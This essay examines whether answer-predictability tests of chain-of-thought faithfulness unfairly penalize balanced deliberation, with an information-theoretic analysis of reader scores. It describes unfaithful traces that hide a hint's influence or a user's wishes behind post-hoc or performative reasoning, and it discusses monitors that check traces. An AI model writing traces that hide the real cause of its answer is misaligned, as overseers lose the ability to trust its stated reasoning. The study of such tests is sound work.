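# Do answer-predictability tests of reasoning faithfulness penalize genuine deliberation?

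## Reasoning traces, faithfulness and deliberation

Many language models write out their working before they give a final answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought or reasoning trace. A user can get one by telling a model to think step by step, and developers train models to produce long ones by rewarding good final answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, adds the squares of the legs to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30.

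People want to treat such text as a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have built tests of whether it is one. In some of these tests, a reader, either a person or a second model, tries to infer the first model's answer from the trace. If the reader can't, the trace gets a low score. That seems fair for the triangle, where anyone who follows the steps gets 30, but less obviously fair when a model has weighed several considerations against each other and the choice was close.

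### Why people read traces

Writing a reasoning trace is part of how a model works out its answer. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that this limits what it can work out in one go. By writing down intermediate results and reading them back, it can take as many steps as the problem needs. So there is some reason to expect a trace to contain real information about how the model reached its answer.

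Researchers also have few alternatives to reading traces. An answer alone reveals little about how the model reached it, since a memorised fact and a real derivation can lead to the same choice on a multiple-choice test. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the internal activity of the leading models either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that safety researchers also search traces for things the model leaves out of its reply, and sometimes catch deception that way. Researchers use traces well beyond safety work. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it classed 217 as relying on traces to explain what the model was doing internally.

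### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace represents the process that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the program reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because the judge will act on it. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation only approximates a process, and anyone who demands perfection will find a counterexample to every method.

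Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, allow a faithful trace to contain errors, provided that the errors belong to the model's real reasoning. If a model adds 25 and 144, gets 159 and uses that result in later steps, a faithful trace contains the 159. A flawless derivation is unfaithful if the model had the answer from memory and the derivation played no part in producing it. Barez and colleagues list soundness among four conditions for a faithful trace and call the four jointly necessary, even though they grant that soundness isn't strictly required because a model can itself reason badly. Leaving soundness out of the conditions avoids this inconsistency.

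A trace is complete when it discloses every factor that mattered to the answer. A trace can be accurate but incomplete if, for example, it cites two reasons that affected the answer and omits a third that mattered just as much. Barez and colleagues ask only for a report of the causally important parts of the computation, not all of it. Researchers disagree about whether an incomplete trace is unfaithful, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that critics have confused incompleteness with unfaithfulness.

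### Three families of test

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every faithfulness test measures a proxy and makes its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can therefore vary across tasks and models. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) goes further, arguing that tests that look only at a model's outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests relevant here fall into three families.

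In an answer-predictability test, a reader sees the model's reasoning trace without the answer and predicts which answer the model gave. The more accurate the prediction, the higher the trace scores.

A truncation test cuts the reasoning trace short and forces the model to answer immediately. Related tests delete, insert or corrupt steps in the trace. If the answer stays the same under all these changes, the trace probably wasn't producing it.

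A counterfactual-intervention test changes something in the question and checks whether the trace accounts for any change in the answer. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with an answer before an exam, then checking whether the student's written reasoning mentions the note.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines three properties that roughly correspond to these families. P stands for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

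- Sufficiency means that the trace alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C) is low, entropy being a standard measure of uncertainty.
- Necessity means that the answer depends causally on the trace, so that disturbing the trace changes the answer.
- Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. This is narrower than completeness in Barez and colleagues' sense, since it covers only information that was in the prompt.

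Jia and colleagues treat the three conditions as logically independent and require all of them for faithfulness. Their example is a trace that is sufficient although the model never used it. They don't pursue the reverse case, where a trace can be necessary but insufficient because every paragraph influences the answer but different paragraphs push it in opposite directions.

### What counts as deliberation

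The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of Sarah, who has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. She can't do both, so the two reasons compete. The promise outweighs her need for rest if she is only a little tired, but it might not if she were ill. Suppose Sarah asks a language model what to do, and it writes one paragraph about the promise and another about how tired she is, then answers that she should go.

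*On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso, 2020) adopts the philosopher Derk Pereboom's definition of deliberation as an active mental process of figuring out what to do among incompatible alternatives. The process may include weighing reasons but doesn't have to. To deliberate rationally, an agent must also meet two conditions. The openness condition is that she isn't already certain which option she will take. The efficacy condition is that she believes her deliberation will make a difference, meaning that if she comes to judge one option best, she will normally act on that judgement.

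A puzzle from Peter van Inwagen shows why openness isn't enough for deliberation. A man in a room with two doors believes one is locked but has no idea which. He is uncertain which door he will leave by, but he can't deliberate about it, because the lock will determine his exit whatever he concludes.

Both of these conditions concern the agent's beliefs, and it is hard to know what a language model believes about its own next move. For testing purposes it's better to put the conditions on the process, and to require weighing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* places at the centre of practical reasoning. A model deliberates, in the sense used from here on, when:

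1. several considerations bear on the choice;
2. the outcome is open for part of the trace;
3. changing a consideration, or its weight, would change the outcome.

A tester can check the openness condition by stopping the trace partway and having the model finish it many times. If the answers vary, the outcome was still open at that point. An outcome that is open partway through can still be settled by the end, and in most deliberation it presumably is. Close calls are the narrower set of cases in which the answer still varies when the model is rerun from the same finished trace.

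*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a suitable test for the condition about changing a consideration. The tester rewrites the prompt to change the factors that the trace presents as decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as its stated reasoning implies. For Sarah, the new prompt might say that she is in bed with a fever. If the model still tells her to go, and would do so however ill she was, then the paragraph about tiredness did not affect its answer. But sometimes several reasons each suffice for the answer, which philosophers call overdetermination. Removing one of them then changes nothing, so the tester has to change several together.

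The model might instead have settled on "go" before writing the first word, then produced exactly the same two paragraphs of pros and cons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning and describes the answer as pre-committed. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use the term performative reasoning for cases where a model keeps producing text that reads as step-by-step thought without disclosing that it is already confident. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ask whether the model decided before or after thinking.

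Every sentence in the after-the-fact list can be true. The promise and the tiredness are both real reasons, and the model may even have considered both before it began to write. But the model had nothing left to decide while it was writing. The list and a trace of genuine deliberation can still match word for word, and a reader who has only the words must then make the same prediction from both. An answer-predictability test therefore can't, on its own, distinguish deliberation from an imitation of it.

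### The charge and the reply

One objection to answer-predictability tests is that they can favor less accurate traces. A reader who sees Sarah's trace without the answer finds a decent case for going and a decent case for resting, can't tell which the model chose, and guesses. The trace therefore scores poorly for faithfulness. But if the model really did find the reasons nearly even, an accurate trace should look nearly even. Had the model left out the paragraph about tiredness, the reader would have easily predicted "go", and the trace would have scored higher despite being less accurate.

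This charge applies to *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which defines a faithful explanation as one that enables a listener model to reach the speaker's conclusion without seeing the speaker's answer. The listener gets only the opening part of the trace and continues from there, which penalizes a model even more if it changes its mind late. The paper also says that excessive backtracking, where a model breaks off with a "Wait" and tries another approach, "may indicate unfaithfulness", although it accepts that some backtracking helps. But changes of direction are to be expected while an outcome is open. Jia and colleagues note that a vague or off-topic trace leaves H(A | C) high. A specific and relevant trace that is balanced between answers also leaves it high, so the entropy figure cannot distinguish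 the two cases.

Defenders of the tests can fairly reply that someone overseeing the model wants to know why it told Sarah to go, and the trace doesn't explain that. It lists two reasons but omits that the promise counted for more. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify the important factors and to describe correctly how they relate to one another in guiding the decision. A list of reasons without weights meets only the first requirement. Zaman and Srivastava, who are much more favorable to traces, likewise hold that in practice a trace has enough detail when an outside observer could reproduce the prediction from it. A model that always argued both sides and then decided on a ground it never mentioned would look scrupulous while hiding why it decided as it did.

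Jacovi and Goldberg point out that prediction-based tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. In Sarah's case, this assumption favours the defenders. If a reader follows the trace and concludes "stay home", the reader has reasoned differently from the model, most likely in how much weight to give the promise, which the trace didn't specify.

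*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores traces for coverage, meaning whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. This requirement supports the defenders of predictability tests, but the scoring doesn't penalise a trace for exploring wrong paths or for passages that contradict the final answer. Under such a rule, a trace would lose marks for a missing verdict but not for the weighing that precedes it. Sarah's trace would need only one more sentence, such as "she's only a little tired, so the promise matters more." When a deliberation reaches a verdict on stated grounds, the model can write it down, so it seems fair to penalise the trace if the model doesn't.

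The harder case is one where no such sentence would be true, because the reasons came out even and something close to chance settled the answer. Emmons and colleagues make an exception for a similar case. On multiple-choice questions, they give full marks to a trace that admits to a random guess, because the guess isn't hidden. They add that a model could exploit this rule by reasoning badly and claiming to have guessed. A plain answer-predictability test makes no such exception, since a reader who knows that the model guessed still can't predict the answer.

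A low score on a balanced trace can therefore mean that the model had a tie-breaker and left it out, or that it had none to report. Measuring how often the tests penalize the second kind of trace would require giving the same reader balanced and one-sided traces that are equally faithful. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence has to come from the mathematics of the score and from experiments designed for other purposes.

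## How a reader is asked to recover the answer

Designing an answer-predictability test means deciding what the reader sees, what kind of reply it may give, and how to score that reply. These choices can change the score of the same trace. Researchers have also disagreed about what a successful prediction means. In 2020, one group treated a reader's ability to name the answer from the explanation alone as a nuisance to correct for, while another group made it a requirement of faithfulness in 2026.

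### Recovery as a confound

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict a model's outputs. The models it tested answered commonsense questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another, and gave a short explanation rather than a long reasoning trace. The reader was a second language model, T5-Base, trained to predict the first model's answers.

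The obvious score is the share of answers that the reader predicts correctly, but two things can inflate it. The reader may be able to guess the answer from the question, in which case the explanation added nothing, or the explanation may give the answer away, which is called leakage. For example, one question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted," so a reader could pick "exhaustion" without seeing the question.

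Hase and colleagues therefore have the reader make three predictions for each example: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The leakage indicator k is 1 if the reader gets the model's answer right from the explanation alone, and 0 if it doesn't. Write x for the question, ê for the explanation and ŷ for the model's answer, and let 1[ŷ | x, ê] equal 1 when the reader correctly predicts ŷ from x and ê. Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability, or LAS, is then:

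LAS₀ = average of (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the examples with k = 0

LAS₁ = average of (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the examples with k = 1

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Each group's score is the reader's accuracy with the question and explanation minus its accuracy with the question alone. LAS averages the two scores, giving the groups equal weight regardless of size. For example, if 90 of 100 explanations leak, the reader might answer 72 of those 90 correctly from the question alone and 81 with the explanation, a gain of 10 percentage points. On the other 10, it might answer five correctly from the question alone and four with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. LAS would then be zero, although overall accuracy rose from 77% to 85%.

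The equal weighting matters because most explanations leak the label. Using T5 as the reader, Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations did so about 85% of the time on CoS-E (commonsense questions) and 97% on e-SNLI (sentence pairs). They conclude that raw accuracy reveals little about these explanations, not that the explanations are bad. On e-SNLI, a reader with the human explanation was right 98.36% of the time, but the LAS was only 4.31 points. When three of the researchers acted as the reader on 600 examples, their leakage indicator correlated with T5's at 0.53, and they found more leaks than T5 did.

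LAS doesn't penalize a balanced explanation much. If Sarah's trace argues for both going and resting, a reader probably can't recover the answer from it alone, so it counts as non-leaking. It then loses points only if a reader who also has the question predicts worse with the trace than without it. A persuasive paragraph about rest could cause this in a trace that ends in "go", and non-leaking explanations from one of the models in the experiment did tend to mislead the reader.

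The same experiment also compared models that wrote an explanation for a particular answer with models that wrote one from the question alone. The explanations written for an answer scored higher in all four comparisons. In one design, they scored 4.34 on the sentence pairs, compared with −15.83 for those written from the question alone. So even after the correction for leakage, predictability scores were higher for text written with the answer already known, as post-hoc reasoning is. In the other design, however, the model wrote an explanation for every option and used them to choose, so those explanations did help to produce the answer.

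The correction for leakage may not work well either. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) made deliberately poor explanations by withholding information from the model that wrote them. In their version of the sentence-pair task, a picture replaced the first sentence. Explanations written from the answer label alone should have scored lower on LAS than those written from the label, the picture and the remaining sentence, but they scored slightly higher (0.068 against 0.047). Sia, Belyy and colleagues also warn that averaging the two groups may not remove the effect of leakage when nearly every explanation leaks.

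### Recovery as a requirement

Jia and colleagues consider a trace faithful if everything in the prompt that affects the answer does so through the trace, with nothing bypassing it. Someone who has only a faithful trace should therefore be able to tell what the answer was. Recovering the answer from the text alone, which sets k to 1 in LAS, counts in the trace's favor here.

LAS and the information-flow framework disagree partly because they test different kinds of text. A one-sentence explanation attached to an answer can easily just restate that answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and is supposed to lead to it, so there is nothing wrong with the triangle trace ending in 30. But neither approach checks whether a verdict comes with reasons. The sentence "she's only a little tired, so the promise matters more" reveals the answer and also shows how the reasons compared. LAS counts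 it as a leak and the information-flow framework counts it as a success, but each would classify a bare "so she should go" the same way it classifies the fuller sentence.

The framework turns its three properties into measurements as follows, with P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer.

- **Sufficiency** is H_q(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer of a separate reference model q that has read only the trace. Lower is better. Jia and colleagues use a separate model because it would be circular to ask the one that wrote the trace.
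- **Completeness** compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the prompt, while the trace stays in view. The measure, KL-DE, is D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)), where D_KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A small value suggests that the trace already contains what mattered in the prompt.
- **Necessity** hides the trace instead. KL-Nec is D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)), and a large value suggests that the model was using what it wrote.

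Completeness and necessity also have versions that don't require hiding any text. These estimate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each piece of the text. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share.

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with hints added. They kept only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four other language models then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By that standard, 89.4% of the Qwen traces were faithful, against 54.3% of the DeepSeek traces. A good measure should therefore rate Qwen as more faithful without access to the judges' labels. Sufficiency, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec all did, but KL-Nec rated DeepSeek as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin.

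This is weak evidence for using sufficiency as a general measure of faithfulness. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are shares of the same total, so when one rises the other tends to fall, and their agreement is closer to one result than two. The sufficiency result may also arise because a trace that shows the model following a hint usually identifies the hinted answer, so the reader can easily recover it. This may not be true of traces produced without a hint.

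The standard itself is open to dispute, since on Zaman and Srivastava's view an unmentioned hint may show only that a trace is incomplete.

More importantly for deliberation, the validation included no tasks that require weighing competing reasons. Each science question has one right answer, and the selected cases are those in which a single known factor, the hint, changed the answer. The framework's other experiments use arithmetic, code repair and competition mathematics. The validation therefore gives some reason to think that high entropy goes with a concealed hint, but no reason to treat high entropy as a sign of concealment when the trace sets out two good reasons for different answers.

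### What the reader sees

A tester has to choose whether to show the reader the original question. Sullivan and Koller (2026) hid it in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They wanted to know whether models develop odd, hard-to-follow language when training rewards only correct final answers. They trained small models on grade-school mathematics and had three other small models guess each submitted answer from part of the trace. If those readers had seen the question, they could have solved the problem and ignored the trace. They were scored on agreement with the trained model's answer, even when it was wrong, because the test measures predictability.

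A test that hides the question from the reader can penalize a trace for relying on that question. Suppose the model writes that Sarah's promise comes first but doesn't repeat what she promised. The trace contains a clear verdict with a reason, but a reader who hasn't seen the question can't name the answer.

Showing the question causes the opposite problem, because a reader may be able to answer without the trace. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models a problem along with traces from stronger models. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy multiple-choice test, the weaker models differed in accuracy before they had seen any of the trace, and their ranking mostly held as they saw more of it. In Sarah's case, a reader who expects language models to favor promises could predict "go" from the question and score well on almost any trace. LAS subtracts the question-only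 prediction because the trace would otherwise get credit for the reader's expectations.

The next choice is how much of the trace to show. Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at ten points, showing readers anywhere from none of it to nine-tenths, so readers never see the last tenth. This does little harm in their example, where the model adds $12 for notebooks to $4 for pens, because a reader can work out the total after seeing a little over 60% of the text. But a deliberation may spend nine-tenths of its length on the arguments and give its verdict in the last sentence. The reader would then fail at every cut, even though the full trace makes the answer clear.

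Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, also penalize late verdicts. They gave weak models progressively longer openings of 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models. Their main measure averages the weak models' accuracy over all the openings, so a trace scores low if its answer becomes clear only at the end. Another measure gives higher scores to traces in which the weak models' first successes come at many different points, and by design gives low scores to traces whose crucial logic arrives only at the end.

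Their results count less against traces that change direction. Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote long traces with frequent backtracking, and still ranked first, third and fourth on the main measure. GPT-OSS-120B backtracked less and ranked eleventh. So changing course doesn't by itself stop a reader from recovering the answer. But these were mathematics, science and law-school logic problems, where a false start usually ends with the model finding an error that rules out the abandoned answer. By contrast, when Sarah's model turns from the promise to her tiredness, the promise is still a good reason to go.

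Testers also have to decide how to handle the sentence that states the answer. When Cheng and colleagues made readers answer at once on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace. Being able to copy the answer helps explain how readers that solved only 16% to 46% of the problems on their own came close to the stronger models' accuracy when given the full traces. On MMLU-Pro, however, 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared.

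Roytburg and colleagues recomputed their scores using only openings in which the correct answer had not yet appeared. The new ranking of models correlated with the old one at 0.84 on average, so stated answers don't seem to matter much for comparing models on problems of this kind. Removing the last sentence of Sarah's trace, however, would matter a great deal. Unlike the steps of a calculation, which still imply the total after it is deleted, two paragraphs about a promise and a need for rest don't imply which counts for more. Deleting the verdict may therefore delete the only record of the weighing.

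### What the reader may reply

If the reader must name one option, it has to guess when a trace is evenly balanced between two, and it will be right half the time. A reader that gives probabilities can put 50% on each, which at least shows that it was unsure. Some tests also accept "N/A".

A test may also let the reader reason before it answers, which changes what the test measures. Cheng and colleagues tested readers with and without this option on the same traces. When readers could continue the reasoning on AIME problems, 88.11% of their first successes came before the answer appeared in the trace, nearly the reverse of the result when they had to answer immediately. The researchers then examined 494 openings that didn't yet contain the answer but had enabled a reader to solve a problem it couldn't solve alone. About half supplied a useful approach, such as an equation or a way to divide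 the problem into cases, and nearly all the others supplied concrete intermediate results.

In mathematics, having a reader continue a partial trace is a reasonable way to test whether the trace contains useful reasoning. The problem has one right answer, so a reader who continues correctly will reach the same answer as a correct model. But a reader who continues Sarah's trace has to weigh some of the considerations itself, so the trace gains or loses credit for the reader's judgment.

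### How the reply becomes a score

Suppose the model told Sarah to go, and four readers, each given a different trace, estimate the probability of that answer. Accuracy measures only whether the option the reader rated most likely was the model's answer. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the model's answer. Entropy measures how spread out the reader's probabilities are, regardless of what the model answered. The table gives log-loss and entropy in bits, and lower is better for both.

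| Reader's probability for "go" | Accuracy | Log-loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | right | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 55% | right | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 50% | a coin flip | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | wrong | 4.32 | 0.29 |

Of the three measures, accuracy penalizes close but decided deliberation the least, because a trace that leaves the reader 55% sure of the answer gets the same score as one that leaves the reader 95% sure. Under entropy, the 55% trace scores almost as badly as a tie. Entropy also gives the same good score to a reader who is confidently wrong as to one who is confidently right.

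The sufficiency measure in the information-flow framework is an entropy. For a single trace, it is −Σ q(a | C) log q(a | C), summed over the possible answers a, so the score doesn't depend on the answer the model actually gave. Suppose the model argues only for rest and then tells Sarah to go. The reader is nearly sure that the answer was "rest", so the trace scores 0.29. A trace that fairly reports two closely matched reasons scores about 1, which is worse on this measure even though the trace is less misleading. Jia and colleagues also require completeness and necessity, and either could catch the mismatch, but a tester who used sufficiency alone would miss it.

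Entropy is easier to defend if the reader is well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gives 95% probability are the model's answer 95% of the time. Average entropy then equals average log-loss, and confident mistakes are rare enough not to matter much. But testers can't assume calibration. Hase and colleagues scored right and wrong predictions instead of probabilities because T5's probabilities were uncalibrated. The probabilities they used to gauge leakage clustered just above chance, and they had to rescale them before using them as a finer measure. The validation of the information-flow framework compares average entropies for the two models but doesn't report how often the answer the reader rated most likely was the one the model gave.

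There is related evidence that low entropy is a poor sign of correctness. In an experiment reported in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), researchers stopped traces at several points, sampled eight endings from each, and measured how much the answers varied. The entropy fell along the trace and ended low whether or not the final answer was correct. This experiment compares a model's confidence with the truth, rather than a reader's confidence with a model's answer, so it supports the point only by analogy. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) makes the general point that these entropies are properties of the predictor's own distribution and track correctness only under further conditions.

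Log-loss seems the best of the three. A reader minimizes its average loss by reporting its honest probabilities, and its loss is large when it is sure of the wrong answer. The loss on an evenly balanced trace is still a full bit, even if no reader could have done better.

### Who the reader is

When Hase and colleagues rescored the human explanations of sentence pairs with RoBERTa-Large as the reader instead of T5-Base, the LAS fell from 4.31 to −1.09. The explanations appeared helpful with T5-Base but, if anything, slightly harmful with RoBERTa-Large. Sia and colleagues object in principle to this dependence on the reader. Faithfulness is supposed to be a relation between an explanation and the model it explains, but the score can change while both stay the same.

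The gap between readers can be very large when one of them is the model that wrote the trace. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much they could cut from the end of a correct trace before a reader stopped giving the correct answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they could cut 90.9% of the steps in Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces when the model read its own work, but only 31.0% when the reader was gpt-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were much closer, at 69.0% and 58.2%. Across all the models and problem sets, the gap ranged from about 9 to 60 percentage points.

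Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at reading its own style. That may be part of the explanation, but the readers were also shown the problem, and Qwen3 could often answer correctly after a single step of its trace. It may therefore have been solving the problem rather than reading the reasoning. A strong reader can fill gaps in a trace from its own knowledge, while a weak one can fail to follow a complete trace. Jia and colleagues note a similar weakness in the version of their necessity measure that uses an outside reader. If that reader can solve the task from the prompt, hiding the trace hardly affects its answer, even when the model under test relied on the trace.

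Sullivan and Koller also tried readers that were close relatives of the writer, meaning copies of the same base model trained in the same way from different random starting points. They compared traces from models trained by reinforcement learning with traces from models trained to imitate worked solutions. For the Qwen models, the two kinds of trace were about equally easy for outside readers, with a difference of 0.02 on a summary score. The reinforcement-learning traces were much easier for relatives, with a difference of 0.56. Some of that difference may come from mathematical skill, since the reinforcement-learning relatives were better at mathematics. It shrank to 0.39 when the researchers compared models of similar accuracy.

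Roytburg and colleagues found much more stability. Two different weak readers' rankings of the 12 reasoning models correlated at 0.90, and stronger readers largely agreed with them. This is compatible with the other results, because a ranking can stay the same even when every score changes. A tester can probably rely on a range of readers to tell which of two models writes more readable mathematics, but can't conclude that a particular trace is unfaithful just because its score is below some threshold.

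The same study shows why a low score needn't mean a trace is unfaithful. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but came second to last at helping weak readers. A concise trace may omit steps that a weak reader needs but the model did not need to write down. Such a trace is hard to use but could still be an accurate account of how the model got its answer.

Whether a reader can predict the answer from Sarah's trace also depends on how similar the reader's priorities are to the model's. When Hase and colleagues took the reader's role, they found that humans were better at predicting humans and models were better at predicting models, by 12.83 points on average. A model closely related to Sarah's might also put promises first and predict "go" from a perfectly balanced trace, while a person with different priorities might predict "rest". The related model's success would make the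 trace look sufficient, even though the weight given to promises, which decided the answer, appears nowhere in the text.

Testers could give each trace to a model closely related to the one that wrote it and to an unrelated model of similar ability. If only the related model can recover the answer, the trace probably depends on something that model shares with the one that wrote the trace and the text leaves out. The published comparisons all used tasks with an answer key, so nobody yet knows how much the two models' results would differ on questions like Sarah's.

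## Why an undecided trace scores badly

A reader who gives "go" and "rest" 50% each loses one bit, whichever answer the model gave. The model may not have settled on an answer, the trace may have left out something that mattered, or the reader may have missed something in the trace. The score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but two standard identities from information theory split the average loss into parts that roughly match them.

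### Where the loss comes from

A reader sees only the trace C and predicts the model's answer A to the prompt P. The true probability of each answer, p, is how often the model gives it, and q is the probability the reader assigns to it. The reader's log-loss on one trace is −log₂ q(A | C).

Even a perfect reader loses, on average, the entropy of the thing predicted. An imperfect reader loses more, and the extra is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the reader's:

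average loss = H(A | C) + average D_KL(p(A | C) ‖ q(A | C))

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace. Some of it would disappear if the reader also had the prompt, and some would not:

H(A | C) = H(A | P, C) + I(A; P | C)

Putting the two together gives three parts, none of which can be negative:

average loss = H(A | P, C) + I(A; P | C) + average D_KL(p(A | C) ‖ q(A | C))

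H(A | P, C) is the uncertainty about the model's answer that remains for someone who has the question and the finished trace. The model had nothing else to go on, so this uncertainty is its own indecision. It is close to zero when the model almost always gives the same answer from the finished trace, and highest when its answers split evenly. No reader can get an average loss below H(A | P, C).

I(A; P | C) measures how much the prompt helps predict the answer once the trace is known, and Jia and colleagues' completeness condition requires it to be near zero. Suppose some users mention that they would like Sarah to stay at home, and the model goes along with them without acknowledging it in the trace. Identical traces can then lead to different answers because the prompts differ. Of the three parts, this is the one that counts against the trace as a record of what caused the answer. It can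 also be above zero for a harmless reason, when the trace relies on the question without repeating it.

The last part is the reader's shortfall, which is how much worse the reader's predictions are than the trace supports. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar quantity, called the information gap, in monitors, which are models that check traces for signs of misbehavior. One likely source of the shortfall is that readers answer the question themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested this with three kinds of explanation and three language models as readers. In many cases, adding the explanation didn't change the reader's prediction. Explicitly telling the reader to simulate the model being explained didn't bring its predictions closer to that model's behavior.

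If the reader sees the prompt as well, the middle part drops out of the formula:

average loss = H(A | P, C) + average D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ q(A | P, C))

When the reader can see the question, an influence the trace doesn't mention still adds to the shortfall unless the reader notices it in the prompt. The model is equally undecided in both versions, so showing the question doesn't remove the penalty for a close call.

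The shortfall can come from an omission in the trace rather than a mistake by the reader. Suppose the model puts promises above rest in every conversation and never writes that it does. The prompt then explains nothing that the trace doesn't, so the middle part is zero, and the omission lowers the score only because the reader doesn't know the model's priorities. Anwar and colleagues point out that a model monitoring its own traces has no information gap, by construction, so with such a reader the missing priority wouldn't affect the score.

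### Four traces

Suppose the model has written four different traces about Sarah, and a tester has rerun the answer many times from each.

1. The trace gives the promise and the tiredness equal weight, and the model answers "go" in 60% of reruns.
2. The trace is just as balanced, but the model answers "go" in 99% of reruns because of something the text doesn't mention.
3. The trace weighs both considerations, then says that she's only a little tired, so the promise matters more. The model answers "go" in 97% of reruns.
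4. The trace argues only for going, but the argument isn't what produced the answer. The real cause, perhaps a remark about what the user would like to hear, goes unmentioned. The model answers "go" in 99% of reruns.

Suppose also that the reader gives "go" 50% after the balanced traces and 95% after the other two. All losses are in bits.

| Trace | "Go" in reruns | Unavoidable uncertainty | Reader's probability for "go" | Reader's average loss | Avoidable loss |
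|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Balanced, close call | 60% | 0.97 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 2. Balanced, hidden cause | 99% | 0.08 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3. Weighs, then decides | 97% | 0.19 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 4. One-sided, hidden cause | 99% | 0.08 | 95% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The unavoidable uncertainty is the entropy of the model's answers across reruns. For trace 1 it is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97. The reader's average loss is the loss on each answer, weighted by how often the model gives that answer. For trace 3 it is 0.97 × 0.074 + 0.03 × 4.322 = 0.20. The avoidable loss is the reader's average loss minus the unavoidable uncertainty, and on average it equals the sum of the second and third parts of the formula.

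Traces 1 and 2 get the same score, but only the loss after trace 2 was largely avoidable. After trace 1 the reader did almost as well as possible, because even a perfect reader who knew the 60% figure would have lost 0.97 bits. If the cause that trace 2 left out was a remark that appears in only some prompts, the loss belongs to the second part of the formula. If it was a standing preference of the model's, the loss counts as the reader's shortfall, even though the text still lacked what the reader needed.

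Trace 3 loses only 0.20 bits, so the claim that these tests penalize deliberation itself is too broad. A model can argue both sides at length and still score well if it then states which side it chose.

Trace 4 scores best, although it is the least faithful of the four. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives a real example of such a trace. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered E to a multiple-choice mathematics problem. When given a hint that pointed to B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader could easily predict B from that derivation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which is about using language models to explain human choices, warns that a trace can help prediction and still be a rationalization fitted to the outcome.

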